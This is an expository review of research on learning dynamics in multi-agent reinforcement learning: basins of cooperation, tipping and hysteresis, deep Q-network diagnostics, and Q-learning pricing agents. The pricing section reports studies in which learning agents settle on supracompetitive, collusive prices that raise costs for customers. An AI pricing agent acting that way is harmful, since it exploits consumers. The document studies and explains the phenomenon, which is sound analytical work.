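Barfuss (2024), in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, locates another point on the boundary between cooperation and defection. One agent starts by cooperating 95 percent of the time, and the other's starting probability of cooperating varies. Both end up defecting if the second agent starts at 16.47584 percent, but cooperating if it starts at 16.47587 percent.

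After about 180 updates, these two runs stay almost still for more than 200 updates, so learning looks finished, and then they move towards opposite corners. They pause because they approach the saddle, where the forces on them nearly cancel. At a learning rate of 0.1, a small displacement from the boundary grows about tenfold every 83 updates near the saddle, so a run that starts extremely close to the boundary takes hundreds of updates to leave.

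A flat learning curve is therefore weak evidence that learning has finished. A better test is to change the strategies slightly and keep training, because a small change shrinks near an end state but can grow near a saddle. Randomness causes similar small changes in real learners, so they should usually leave the saddle sooner than the equations predict.

### Caring more about the future

Barfuss and colleagues then varied the discount factor, using 250 random starting strategies for each of 31 values. They report that every run ended in defection below about 0.7 and in cooperation above about 0.85. In between, the outcome depended on the starting strategies. Average cooperation rises smoothly across this range, but hardly any pair settles at a middling level, so an average of 50 percent means that about half the runs ended in full cooperation and half in full defection.

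The limits calculated from the payoffs are slightly different. Full cooperation is a strict equilibrium when the discount factor is above 0.67, and full defection is one when it is below 0.91. Between these values, both equilibria attract nearby learners, even where learners that start at random rarely or never reach one of them. For two learners that start with the same strategy, we can calculate the exact starting level of cooperation that separates the two outcomes.

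| Discount factor | Cooperation needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 61% |
| 0.80 | 40% |
| 0.85 | 21% |
| 0.90 | 4% |

These figures also predict the outcome for many pairs of agents that start differently. If both agents start below the relevant figure, they end up defecting, and if both start above it, they end up cooperating. The full boundary is needed only when one agent starts below the figure and the other starts above it.

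The agents' designer chooses their discount factor, but changes in the environment can also tip learning. With the discount factor fixed at 0.75, both cooperation and defection attract learners when the penalty for collapse is between about 3.6 and 7.3. Below that range only defection does, and above it only cooperation does. *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements* (Barfuss, Donges and Bethge, 2024) develops a general theory of such resources. The theory predicts tipping points beyond which cooperation sustains itself even if the actors have no direct social interactions.

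*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* gives exact conditions for related games. In one, each of two agents can give up a payoff of c to benefit the other, and the benefit is larger when the environment is productive than when it is degraded. Any defection degrades the environment, and mutual cooperation restores it. Cooperating in both states is stable if the discount factor exceeds c divided by the difference between the two benefits. With c = 1 and benefits of 5 and 2, the threshold is one third.

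Larger groups find it harder to cooperate because each member has less influence on whether the environment degrades. In the paper's group version, contributions are multiplied by 2.8 in the good state and 1.2 in the bad one. With these multipliers, full cooperation is stable only in groups of four or fewer, however much the agents care about the future.

### Turning basin size into a forecast

If every starting strategy is equally likely, the share of the square that leads to cooperation is the probability of cooperation. With 250 independent random starts, the sampling error in this share is at most about 3 percentage points. If some starting strategies are more likely than others, the error in the probability can be far larger.

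At a discount factor of 0.75, agents whose starting probabilities of cooperating all lie between 0 and 60 percent never end up cooperating, while agents that start between 65 and 100 percent always do. Untrained learners often start with no preference between their actions, so each cooperates with a probability of exactly 50 percent. Such a pair always ends up defecting if the discount factor is below 0.776 and cooperating if it is above. A forecast of "40 percent cooperation" would be wrong for all of these pairs, even if 40 percent of all possible starting points led to cooperation.

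An analyst should therefore weight the starting points by how often they occur. Agents that have already been trained may be concentrated in one corner of the square. Many learners also derive their probabilities from value estimates, and starting points spread evenly over the probabilities are not spread evenly over those estimates. Unweighted basin size is more useful for comparing designs or judging how large a disturbance a system can absorb. For example, suppose one member of a cooperating pair is replaced at a discount factor of 0.75, and the remaining agent cooperates 95 percent of the time. The pair returns to cooperation if the newcomer starts by cooperating 17 percent of the time, but not if it starts at 16 percent.

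### Tipping, and failing to tip back

In the runs above, the discount factor stayed fixed while the agents learned. In another experiment, it rose from 0.6 to about 0.9 in steps of 0.005 and then fell again. The agents carried their strategies over from each step to the next and updated them up to 2,500 times per step. They defected until the discount factor reached about 0.83, then switched to almost full cooperation. As it fell, they kept cooperating until it reached about 0.71.

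This dependence on history is called hysteresis. At a discount factor of 0.75, the pair defects if the discount factor has only ever been lower, but cooperates if it has recently been at 0.85. So if an operator briefly lowers the discount factor of cooperating agents to 0.65 and then restores it to 0.75, the agents may defect permanently.

Barfuss had to use a different learner for this run because actor-critic learners' probability of cooperating gets so close to 0 or 100 percent that the learners practically stop responding to change. The replacement, SARSA, resembles Q-learning but values the next state by the action the agent actually takes there rather than by the best one. With softmax exploration at a fixed temperature, it keeps trying both actions at least occasionally.

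Exploration also explains why the agents switch at 0.83 and 0.71, well inside the range from 0.67 to 0.91 in which both corners are strict equilibria. Just before the upward switch, the "defecting" agents already cooperate about 6 percent of the time. This makes the prosperous state slightly more valuable, so the agents switch to cooperation earlier than they would if they never explored. The width of the hysteresis range therefore depends on how the agents learn as well as on the game.

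### Slowing down as a warning

Near a tipping point, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances because the forces that return it to equilibrium weaken. Ecologists look for this slowing in lakes and fisheries, and Barfuss and colleagues suggest doing the same for learning agents. In their runs from random starts, learning took about twice as long at a discount factor near 0.75 as at low values, and about ten times as long as at high values.

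Those runs measure how long learners take to reach an end state, but an operator would want to know whether agents already in one are about to leave it. For the SARSA learners in the hysteresis run, the equations give the speed at which a defecting pair recovers from a small disturbance affecting both agents equally. Recovery is about 6 percent slower at a discount factor of 0.80 than it is far from the tipping point, 25 percent slower at 0.82, and 58 percent slower at 0.83, just before the switch.

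Recovery does slow before the agents tip, but the slowing appears late. To detect it, an operator would have to disturb the agents repeatedly, or infer the recovery speed from their ordinary fluctuations, while the discount factor was changing slowly. A falling learning rate would also slow recovery and could cause a false alarm. Slowing gives no warning if a random fluctuation carries the agents across the boundary while every parameter stays the same.

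### Noise that promotes cooperation

The averaged equations omit such fluctuations, and in them a pair that starts in the basin of defection can never leave it. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, measured the effect of this omission. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both agents remember the last round. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. In one version, a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator gets −0.2. The agents use ε-greedy exploration.

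Besides constant defection and grim trigger, win-stay, lose-shift can also be stable when both agents use it. An agent using this strategy cooperates if both agents made the same choice in the previous round and defects if they chose differently. If one agent defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then both cooperate again. Under grim trigger, a single accidental defection makes both agents defect until they happen to explore cooperation in the same round.

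When exploration is rare, win-stay, lose-shift is stable in this version of the game if the discount factor exceeds 0.5. A defector gains 0.5 now and loses 1 in the next round, so the loss outweighs the gain when the agent values the next round more than half as much as the current one.

Even when win-stay, lose-shift is stable, agents do not always learn it. Barfuss and Meylahn first ran averaged equations from 250 random sets of starting values, with a discount factor of 0.99. At most 40 to 50 percent of the runs reached win-stay, lose-shift, and only when the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1. They then simulated learners that collect a finite batch of rounds before each update, so their estimates contain sampling error. With batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, more than 80 percent of 1,000 runs ended in win-stay, lose-shift.

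Even in batches this large, the experiences that matter most are rare. With the exploration rate of 0.1 used in these simulations, two defecting agents both cooperate in only one round in 400. A batch of 4,096 rounds therefore gives an agent about ten chances to respond to mutual cooperation, and it responds by cooperating about once every two batches. This makes its estimate of the value of that response very noisy.

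In the simulations, the shares of runs in constant defection and grim trigger first rose and then fell, while the share in win-stay, lose-shift kept growing. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that noise moves learners out of the first two strategies more easily than out of the third. If so, basin sizes describe where learners first settle, but their long-run behaviour depends on how easily they leave each basin.

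*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* calculates such escape rates for two identical Q-learners in a stag hunt. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, and the chance of escape falls exponentially as batches grow. When mutual cooperation pays 4, mutual defection pays 1, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0, noise moves learners into cooperation far more often than out of it. But the direction depends on the payoffs. If mutual defection pays 2 and a lone defector gets 3.5 instead, the paper's formula implies that learners leave cooperation more easily than defection.

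The paper also gives evidence from a changing environment, the two-state game with benefits of 5 and 2. Learners using batches of 64 rounds began by defecting but went on to cooperate in both states. Neither paper tests noise in the collapse game. Noise could be especially strong there, because a defecting pair finds the resource prosperous in only about one round in 21 and learns nothing useful about cooperation in the other rounds.

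Learners can take a long time to escape defection. Barfuss and Meylahn's batch learners needed on the order of 100,000 rounds to reach high cooperation, and learners that updated after every round needed about a million. Cooperation remained common for many combinations of settings, but an exploration rate of 0.3 kept it low, and a rate of 0.03 slowed learning. Barfuss and Meylahn tested only ε-greedy exploration and left open whether softmax learners behave the same way.

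Long periods of cooperation can also come from poor value estimates. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) studies ordinary Q-learners that play the prisoner's dilemma without memory of past rounds. These agents cannot reward or punish each other, yet they sometimes cooperate for so long that an observer would think they had settled on cooperating. The cooperation is temporary, and another agent could exploit it.

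The averaged equations don't capture this behaviour because they leave out the lag in a Q-learner's estimates for rarely played actions. They also predict that the discount factor has no effect in this game, but in Goll and colleagues' more accurate model, raising it far enough makes the agents oscillate forever. An experimenter can test whether incentives sustain cooperation by making one agent defect and checking whether it earns more in the long run. In the collapse game at a discount factor of 0.75, an agent that defects against one that always cooperates loses more from future collapses than it gains immediately.

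## Deep reinforcement learners compared with the equations

Each learner so far has kept a separate number for every action in every state. A deep Q-network estimates the same values with a neural network. All the estimates share the network's weights, so learning about one action also changes the estimates for the others. The agent usually learns from stored experience, some of it collected when the other agents behaved differently. It also computes its targets with an older copy of the network, which it replaces only occasionally. Nobody has derived a short equation for the average path of two such learners. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained such learners and compared their paths with those of the replicator equation.

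### Where the equation held and where it failed

The experiments used four games (the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, the stag hunt and Chicken) and three kinds of learner. The first was ordinary Q-learning with softmax exploration. The second was policy gradient, which adjusts action probabilities directly and, much like the replicator equation, makes an action more likely when its payoff beats the agent's average. The third was the deep Q-network, with each agent treating the other as part of its environment.

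With small enough learning rates, Q-learning and policy gradient stayed close to the replicator paths, as theory predicts. Deep Q-networks with softmax exploration matched the equation less well. In matching pennies, their cycles grew, whereas the replicator orbit is a closed loop. Rudd-Jones and colleagues attribute the departures to extra randomness from approximating values with a network, from gradient updates and from the older copy of the network used to compute targets. But multiplicative weights also spirals outwards in this game without a neural network, so finite step size may contribute. Stale experience and stale targets could also widen the cycles, because an agent that responds to its opponent's past behaviour overshoots. The study doesn't vary these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which is responsible.

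In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets −1 if neither swerves and 2 if both do. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 4. Replicator learners end up with one driver swerving, usually the one that was more likely to swerve at the start. The deep Q-networks drifted towards defection, which in this game presumably means not swerving. If both agents drift that way, they approach a crash, which isn't an equilibrium because either driver would do better by swerving.

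Most runs of the prisoner's dilemma ended near mutual defection, as the equation predicts, but some apparently ended near mutual cooperation, which the replicator equation can't reach from any mixed start. This reading assumes that the labels in the paper's payoff matrix are swapped, as they seem to be. The matrix gives each player 1 if both choose "C" and 3 if both choose "D", and it gives 5 to a player who chooses "C" against "D". "C" is therefore the better choice whatever the other player does, as defection should be. The runs that ended near cooperation might not have stayed there. In the work by Goll and colleagues, Q-learners without memory cooperated for long periods before returning to defection.

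The paper also calls hare the risk-dominant choice in its stag hunt, meaning the better choice for a hunter who has no idea what the other hunter will do. But in the printed payoffs, stag yields 4 or 0 and hare yields 3 or 0, so such a hunter should choose stag. Anyone repeating the study should check both matrices against the code.

### Four ways to measure a training run

For agents that the equation doesn't describe, Rudd-Jones and colleagues measure the training run directly. They treat the agents' parameters as a position that moves at every update, partly at random, and apply four diagnostics to its path. For example, the path of two agents might circle once every 200 updates, with some noise.

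The stationary distribution shows how often the agents visit each region after early training. Our circling agents would leave a blurred ring, while agents that had settled would leave a tight cluster. The study measures the spread as the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix. The distribution doesn't record the order of visits, so two clusters could mean that different runs ended in different places or that each run kept jumping between them.

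The largest Lyapunov exponent measures how fast nearby paths separate. To estimate it from one run, the researchers take each state, find the most similar state at a clearly different time, and follow both forward. The exponent is the slope over time of the average logarithm of the distance between them. In the paper's interpretation, a negative exponent indicates a noisy rest point, a value near zero indicates a cycle or neutral stability, and a positive value is evidence of chaos.

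A recurrence plot has time on both axes and a dot wherever the agents' states at the two times are close. Our circling agents would produce diagonal lines 200 updates apart, because each lap retraces the one before. Pure noise produces scattered dots. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (Bradley and Kantz, 2015) describes these plots as one of the few tools that work when the system's behaviour changes during the recording. But the researchers choose the cut-off for "close" so that a fixed share of pairs, such as 8 percent, gets a dot. Agents that have almost stopped moving therefore still produce a pattern from the tiny fluctuations that remain. That may be why the paper describes the prisoner's dilemma run both as settled and as following a "regular, repeating path".

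The correlation dimension describes the shape of the region the agents visit. It measures how quickly the share of pairs of states within a distance r of each other grows with r. Doubling r leaves the share unchanged at a single point (dimension 0), doubles it on a curve (dimension 1) and quadruples it on a surface (dimension 2). Chaotic attractors often have a dimension that isn't a whole number, so in the paper's key, a fractional value above 1 is a sign of chaos.

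The study reports these values, with 95 percent confidence intervals over eight random seeds:

| | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.039 ± 0.002 | 1.154 ± 0.075 | 2.351 ± 0.103 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | near 0 | 0.438 ± 0.042 | 0.102 ± 0.041 |
| Chicken | near 0 | 0.760 ± 0.034 | 0.118 ± 0.022 |
| Stag hunt | near 0 | 0.628 ± 0.050 | 0.553 ± 0.068 |
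| Simple Spread | near 0 | 0.441 ± 0.064 | 0.956 ± 0.015 |

Simple Spread is a task in which three agents must each cover a different landmark without colliding. It has no replicator equation to check the diagnostics against, so the experiment shows that they can be computed for larger problems but not that they give the right answer there. Rudd-Jones and colleagues conclude that the three agents are in a quasi-cycle, meaning that noise keeps them circling when they would otherwise settle. Yet the dimension is 0.441, almost the same as the 0.438 in the prisoner's dilemma, where they conclude that the agents have reached a fixed point.

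The spread differs between the two, but it isn't comparable across environments. If the parameters were only each agent's probability of choosing its first action, the spread in a two-player game could not exceed 0.5. The 2.351 for matching pennies must therefore come from value estimates or other network quantities, whose scale depends on the payoffs.

### Cycle, chaos or noise

Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe the matching pennies result as cyclical, but by their own key both numbers indicate chaos, because the exponent is positive and the interval for the dimension excludes 1. With an exponent of 0.039 per update, a small gap would grow tenfold about every 59 updates.

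The sensitivity to starting points could be real. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) proves that multiplicative weights with a constant step size is chaotic in zero-sum games, with matching pennies as the illustration. In the space of running payoff totals, a small region of starting points keeps expanding. Deep Q-networks follow a different rule, but their growing cycles look similar.

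Noise could also produce a positive exponent without chaos. *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods* explains that even a tiny amount of noise makes two nearby paths wander apart. On a cycle, nothing pulls back an agent that noise has pushed slightly ahead, so two runs that start close together gradually drift to different parts of the loop. Suppose each state's nearest neighbour is ten times closer than a typical pair, and noise takes 60 updates to spread the two to the typical distance. The average slope is then about 0.038, almost exactly the reported value. Near a rest point, noise restores the typical distance much sooner, perhaps before the measurement window opens, so the slope can be close to zero even though those agents are noisy too.

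A noisy cycle seems to me the most likely of the three explanations. The recurrence plot for matching pennies has regularly spaced diagonals, and a ring thickened by noise would have a dimension somewhat above 1.

The narrow confidence interval doesn't rule this out, because it measures only how much the estimate varies between seeds, and noise would push the estimate up for every seed.

Bradley and Kantz warn that estimates of Lyapunov exponents are often extremely sensitive to the estimation method's settings, and recommend repeating the analysis with different settings and on different parts of the data. *A unified theory of chaos linking nonlinear dynamics and statistical physics* (2010) argues that a positive exponent is neither necessary nor sufficient for deterministic chaos.

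Schreiber describes distinguishing the two explanations by running two copies of the system from slightly different starting points with the same noise. This is easy in a simulation, because researchers can replay the random numbers. If the copies still diverge exponentially, the learning itself is unstable. Researchers could also test the estimators on ordinary Q-learners with small learning rates, for which the right answers are known from theory.

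### What exploration and discounting changed

Rudd-Jones and colleagues also varied two settings of deep Q-networks in matching pennies, this time with ε-greedy exploration. The agents began by choosing at random 90 percent of the time, and this share fell exponentially to a final level. When the final level was zero, the agents' parameters settled. A small positive level produced cycles, and higher levels made the motion less regular. The recurrence plots for four combinations, each from a single run, show the change:

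| | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final exploration 0.05 | Clear cycle | Cycle blurred by noise |
| Final exploration 0.4 | Possible beginnings of chaos | Almost pure noise |

The lower exploration level is 0.0 in the caption but 0.05 in the panels. The value of 0.05 fits better with the finding that agents settle at zero.

The estimates can settle without the players reaching equilibrium. An agent that never explores always plays the side with the higher estimate, so one player may keep losing every round because its outdated estimate of the other side is even lower. Or a player's two estimates may be almost tied, so that tiny changes keep flipping its choice. The diagnostics would show a rest point in both cases.

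*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* seems to reach the opposite conclusion about exploration, but its agents explore differently. They get a bonus for randomness, which moves them towards random play, the equilibrium in matching pennies. Agents using ε-greedy exploration also make random moves, but this exploration doesn't push their preferences towards random play. A safety rule that only required "more exploration" could therefore stabilize one kind of learner and destabilize another.

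The effect of the discount factor is harder to explain. Under the averaged equations, it makes no difference in a game without states, because the discounted future value is the same for both actions. Rudd-Jones and colleagues report that raising it towards 1 suppresses cycling, but the clearest cycle in their recurrence plots appears at 0.99. Any suppression must therefore either begin very close to 1 or depend on something else.

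The exponents in this part of the study are also small. The axis is marked only up to 0.015, well below the 0.039 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. *Testing for Chaos in Deterministic Systems with Noise* notes that a computed exponent of about 0.01 doesn't settle whether a system is chaotic.

### From description to forecast

An equation can be solved before anyone trains an agent. It gives the outcome from every starting point and shows how that outcome changes with the payoffs, but it describes a simplified agent. Rudd-Jones and colleagues object that algorithms lose much of their performance and their ability to handle large problems when they are made deterministic enough for such analysis.

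Their own method works on the agents people train in practice, but only after a training run. They acknowledge that it offers no formal guarantee about which algorithm will produce which attractor, and that its estimates may depend on how much early training they discard and how they reduce the number of dimensions. The study doesn't test forecasting, but its sweeps over exploration and discounting could become a forecasting method if researchers used results from some settings to predict behaviour at others, then ran those to check.

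Garrido-Merchán describes a method that lies between the two approaches. Researchers save trained agents, play them against one another, and record the average payoffs in a table. They then treat each saved agent as an action in a small game and apply the replicator equation to that game. This can predict which of the saved agents would spread if users kept switching to the more successful ones, but not what further training would turn those agents into.

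Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest also using the diagnostics for control, for example by rewarding agents for a negative exponent and a dimension near zero. They haven't tested this, and the target would need to be chosen carefully, because two agents locked into mutual defection would score well, as would a matching pennies player that had stopped exploring and lost every round.

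## Pricing by Q-learning

Agents that remember the last round can, in principle, sustain cooperation by punishing defection, as the folk theorem describes. Among sellers, cooperation means higher prices for customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether Q-learners in a simulated market discover such punishments by themselves, and concluded that they do. Other researchers have reproduced the high prices, but several doubt that punishment sustains those prices.

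### The market and the learners

Two firms sell similar products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. In every period they set their prices at the same time, and each customer buys one of the two products or nothing. Firm i's share of the customers is

qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

and its profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. The 2 stands for the quality of the products. The 0.25 sets how loyal customers are: with a smaller number, more of them would switch to the cheaper product.

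If the firms meet only once, the Nash equilibrium price is about 1.47, and each firm earns 0.223. This is the competitive price, and higher prices are called supracompetitive. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.338 from each. But if one firm charges 1.92, the other does best by charging about 1.66, which earns it 0.412 and leaves the first firm with 0.200. The market is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in which the firms can cooperate to varying degrees.

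The learners chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and remembered both prices from the previous period, so each learner had 225 possible situations and 3,375 value estimates. Calvano and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.95 and used ε-greedy exploration, in which a learner chose a random price with probability exp(−βt) in period t. In their main experiment β was 0.000004, so the learners chose at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods and 2 percent of the time after a million. A session ended when both learners' preferred prices in all 225 situations had stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

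They measured the outcome by the profit gain, (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N), where π is the average profit per firm, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. Over 1,000 sessions the average gain was 85 percent, or a profit of about 0.320 per firm. It stayed between 70 and 90 percent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. The average gain was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four. In roughly a third of the two-firm sessions, prices ended in a cycle, usually of two periods.

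Two control experiments support the idea that punishment matters. Learners without memory priced almost competitively, and so did learners that cared little about the future. At a discount factor of 0.35, the gain was 16 percent, and rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price would alone produce a gain of about 12 percent. Given the profits above, grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price only if the discount factor is at least about 0.4.

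### A forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues then tested directly for the punishment. Once learning had finished, they forced one firm to undercut the other for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price to about 1.54, and within five to seven periods both were back at 1.78. The forced cut lowered the undercutting firm's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. After a small forced cut, both firms then charged even less than the cut price. Calvano and colleagues argue that prices would not have fallen further like this if the system were just returning mechanically to its earlier state.

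Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and got the same response. With learning switched off, they then forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival reacted as it had to a price cut, lowering its own price from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average before raising it again. Epivent and Lambin had already found this reaction to price rises. It does not rule out punishment, since a trigger strategy may respond to any departure from the agreed prices, but it would be odd to punish a competitor for becoming more cooperative.

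In 914 of the pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same final price or cycle. Prices in these pairs would recover from any disturbance, so the recovery is no evidence of a scheme to deter cheating. The overshoot is also weaker evidence than it seems. Calvano and colleagues mapped the strategies from one of their sessions and found that, from all the other starting points, prices first moved towards the low end and then climbed. Prices that follow such a path overshoot after a small cut, whether or not this deters cheating.

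Deterrence works only if cheating is unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that the one-period cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. They also calculated the most profitable plan of any length against each partner's fixed strategy, and it raised profits by 17.5 percent on average. In all but one pair, at least one firm could have gained by deviating. On this evidence, the high prices survived because the learners had never found the profitable deviation.

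This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which both learners were playing best replies in about half the sessions and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2 percent. Part of the gap arises because Calvano and colleagues measure the loss from one wrong price followed by perfect play. At a discount factor of 0.95, an error of that size in every period adds up to about 4 percent. Training may explain more of the gap, since the replication ran for a fixed two million periods and restarted from random prices every 10,000. The replication also audited pairs trained under the original rules, but only five, so the typical gain from cheating under those rules is still uncertain.

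### Cooperation among learners that cannot punish

As Goll and colleagues found, Q-learners with no memory of past rounds can still cooperate for long periods. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain one way this can happen, using a prisoner's dilemma in which two agents each have 2 dollars to keep or to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally. Putting the money in is cooperating. For g = 1.8 the payoffs are:

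| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Agent defects | 3.8 | 2 |

Defecting earns 0.2 more whatever the other agent does. Suppose both agents are Q-learners that maximize only the current round's payoff, with a learning rate of 0.05 and ε-greedy exploration at a rate of 0.1. In 5 percent of rounds, each agent then plays the action with the lower Q-value.

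While both cooperate, each agent's estimate for cooperating stays around 3.51, a little below 3.6 because the other agent occasionally explores. Now and then an agent tries defecting and earns 3.8, so its estimate for defecting slowly rises. Eventually one agent, A, rates defecting above 3.51 and switches to it. Each time B cooperates, it now earns only 1.8 and its estimate for cooperating falls by about 0.085, so B soon switches too.

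Both agents now earn 2 per round. One such round lowers an estimate for defecting from 3.52 to 3.44. The estimates for cooperating hardly change, because a Q-learner updates only the action it has just taken and both agents now rarely cooperate. Cooperating looks better again almost at once, so both agents return to it. It takes four or five successful trials, spread over 80 to 100 rounds, to raise the estimate for defecting back above 3.51, and then the cycle repeats.

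Defecting earns an agent 3.8 instead of 3.6 when the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 1.8 when the other defects. An agent would have to make one of these comparisons to discover that defecting is better. But because the agents switch at nearly the same time, it mostly compares 3.6 with 2. Its estimate for cooperating comes from rounds in which both cooperated, and its low estimate for defecting comes from rounds in which both defected. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the agents' errors spontaneous coupling. It arises even though neither agent threatens the other or remembers what the other did.

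These Q-learners follow averaged equations much like those for the simpler learning rules. If both agents start with the same estimates, cooperation can persist only when the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

| Growth factor g | Exploration rate above which cooperation disappears |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 42% |
| 1.8 | 67% |

Below the threshold, the dynamics have two basins of attraction, so the agents' initial estimates determine whether they end up defecting or in the cooperative cycle. For g = 1.8 and an exploration rate of 0.1, the equations imply that agents in the cycle prefer cooperation about 99 percent of the time. If the agents start with different estimates from each other, the dynamics can be chaotic, but they remain bounded and their averages are similar.

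Coupling probably doesn't fully explain the original pricing result, because the memoryless learners in that study priced almost competitively. The difference may be due to exploration, which faded to nothing in that study but stays constant in Banchio and Mantegazza's. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) cites Dolgopolov's proof that when ε-greedy exploration becomes vanishingly rare, mutual defection is the only outcome of the prisoner's dilemma that lasts in the long run. Learners with memory could still have the same underlying problem of out-of-date estimates for rarely tried actions.

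### Updating the prices not charged

The coupling disappears if each learner also works out what its other action would have earned and updates both estimates. In the game above, defecting always earns 0.2 more against the same move by the other agent. After every round, the gap between the estimates for defecting and cooperating therefore becomes

new gap = 0.95 × old gap + 0.05 × 0.2.

The gap approaches 0.2 whatever the other agent does, so the learner ends up defecting. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that in any game where each player has an action that is always best, learners that update all their actions at the same rate find that action, as long as they keep playing every action occasionally.

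*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) demonstrated the effect on prices. It simulated two firms that had a cost of 2, chose from 100 prices up to 10, and sold identical goods, so the cheaper firm got every customer. The learners had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. In asynchronous updating, a learner revises only its estimate for the price it charged, while in synchronous updating it revises its estimates for all prices. An intermediate version uses only the fact that demand falls as price rises to infer that a higher price would not have sold more. Each version ran 100 times. The competitive price was 2.03 or 2.13.

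| Updating rule | Lowest final price | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10 |
| Knows that demand slopes down | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |
| Synchronous | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

In one asynchronous run, both firms settled at a price of 8.89 and earned about 3.45 each. Either could have earned about 6.79 by charging one step less. But each firm's estimates for lower prices had fallen in earlier periods, when its rival was charging even less, so it had no reason to try those prices again. The synchronous learners corrected such estimates in every period and reached the competitive price after about 105 periods.

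Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that these learners explore mechanically. The learners start with inflated estimates, drop each price when its returns fall short of its estimate, and never experiment at random. According to the reply, asynchronous learners that do explore at random find genuinely collusive strategies. This is a fair objection to treating the two experiments as the same phenomenon, but it doesn't apply to spontaneous coupling, which occurs among learners that keep exploring at random.

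### More ways to reach a high price

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that Q-learners with one period of memory can lock in a high price when they stop experimenting. In the simplest case, all estimates start at zero and every firm happens to charge the same high price while experimenting. That price is then the only one with a positive estimate, and no firm has learned that undercutting is profitable. The same argument works for the competitive price, so the outcome depends on which prices the firms happen to try while experimenting.

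Their lower bound on the probability of lock-in can be tiny, because it counts only this one path. If two firms choose almost uniformly among 15 prices, the chance that both pick a given price ten times in a row is about 3 in 10²⁴. The theorem shows that lock-in can happen but doesn't explain why the average profit gain in simulations is as high as 85 percent.

Firms that use no reinforcement learning can arrive at similar prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies a common and much simpler method, in which each firm estimates demand from its own past prices and sales, ignoring its rivals' prices, and charges the best price under that estimate.

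Suppose a firm sells 2.5 − p + 0.4r units when it charges p and its rival charges r, and production is free. The competitive price is 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.08. If the two firms' prices vary independently, the firm correctly estimates that raising its price by 1 reduces its sales by 1 unit. If their prices move together, each increase by the rival sends some customers back, and the firm estimates a loss of only 0.6 units. The best price according to that estimate is the monopoly price.

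This correlation can arise without coordination. If firms begin by trying similar prices, all on the same side of the competitive price, they later adjust them in the same direction and their prices become correlated. Baek and colleagues prove that prices then end up above the competitive level. In the limiting case where all firms start with the same average price and vary it very little, they reach the monopoly price if they start below the competitive price. The effect also appeared in simulations calibrated to the Greater Boston rental market.

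Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, find that this outcome is fragile. If firms that ignore their rivals keep varying their prices independently, the correlation fades and prices become competitive. A firm that varies its price more than the others learns more about its own demand, which gives every firm a reason to experiment more. A firm that accounts for its rivals' prices also earns more than one that ignores them, and prices become competitive once such firms are present. High prices that arise this way should therefore last longest where firms stop experimenting early and rarely reconsider their software.

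The explanations so far all involve either a threat or a firm that misses a chance to earn more. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) show that high prices can arise without either. In their model, one seller (the leader) uses any learning rule with vanishing regret, and a second seller (the follower) then chooses its prices knowing how the leader will learn. If the follower earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn a substantial share of monopoly revenue.

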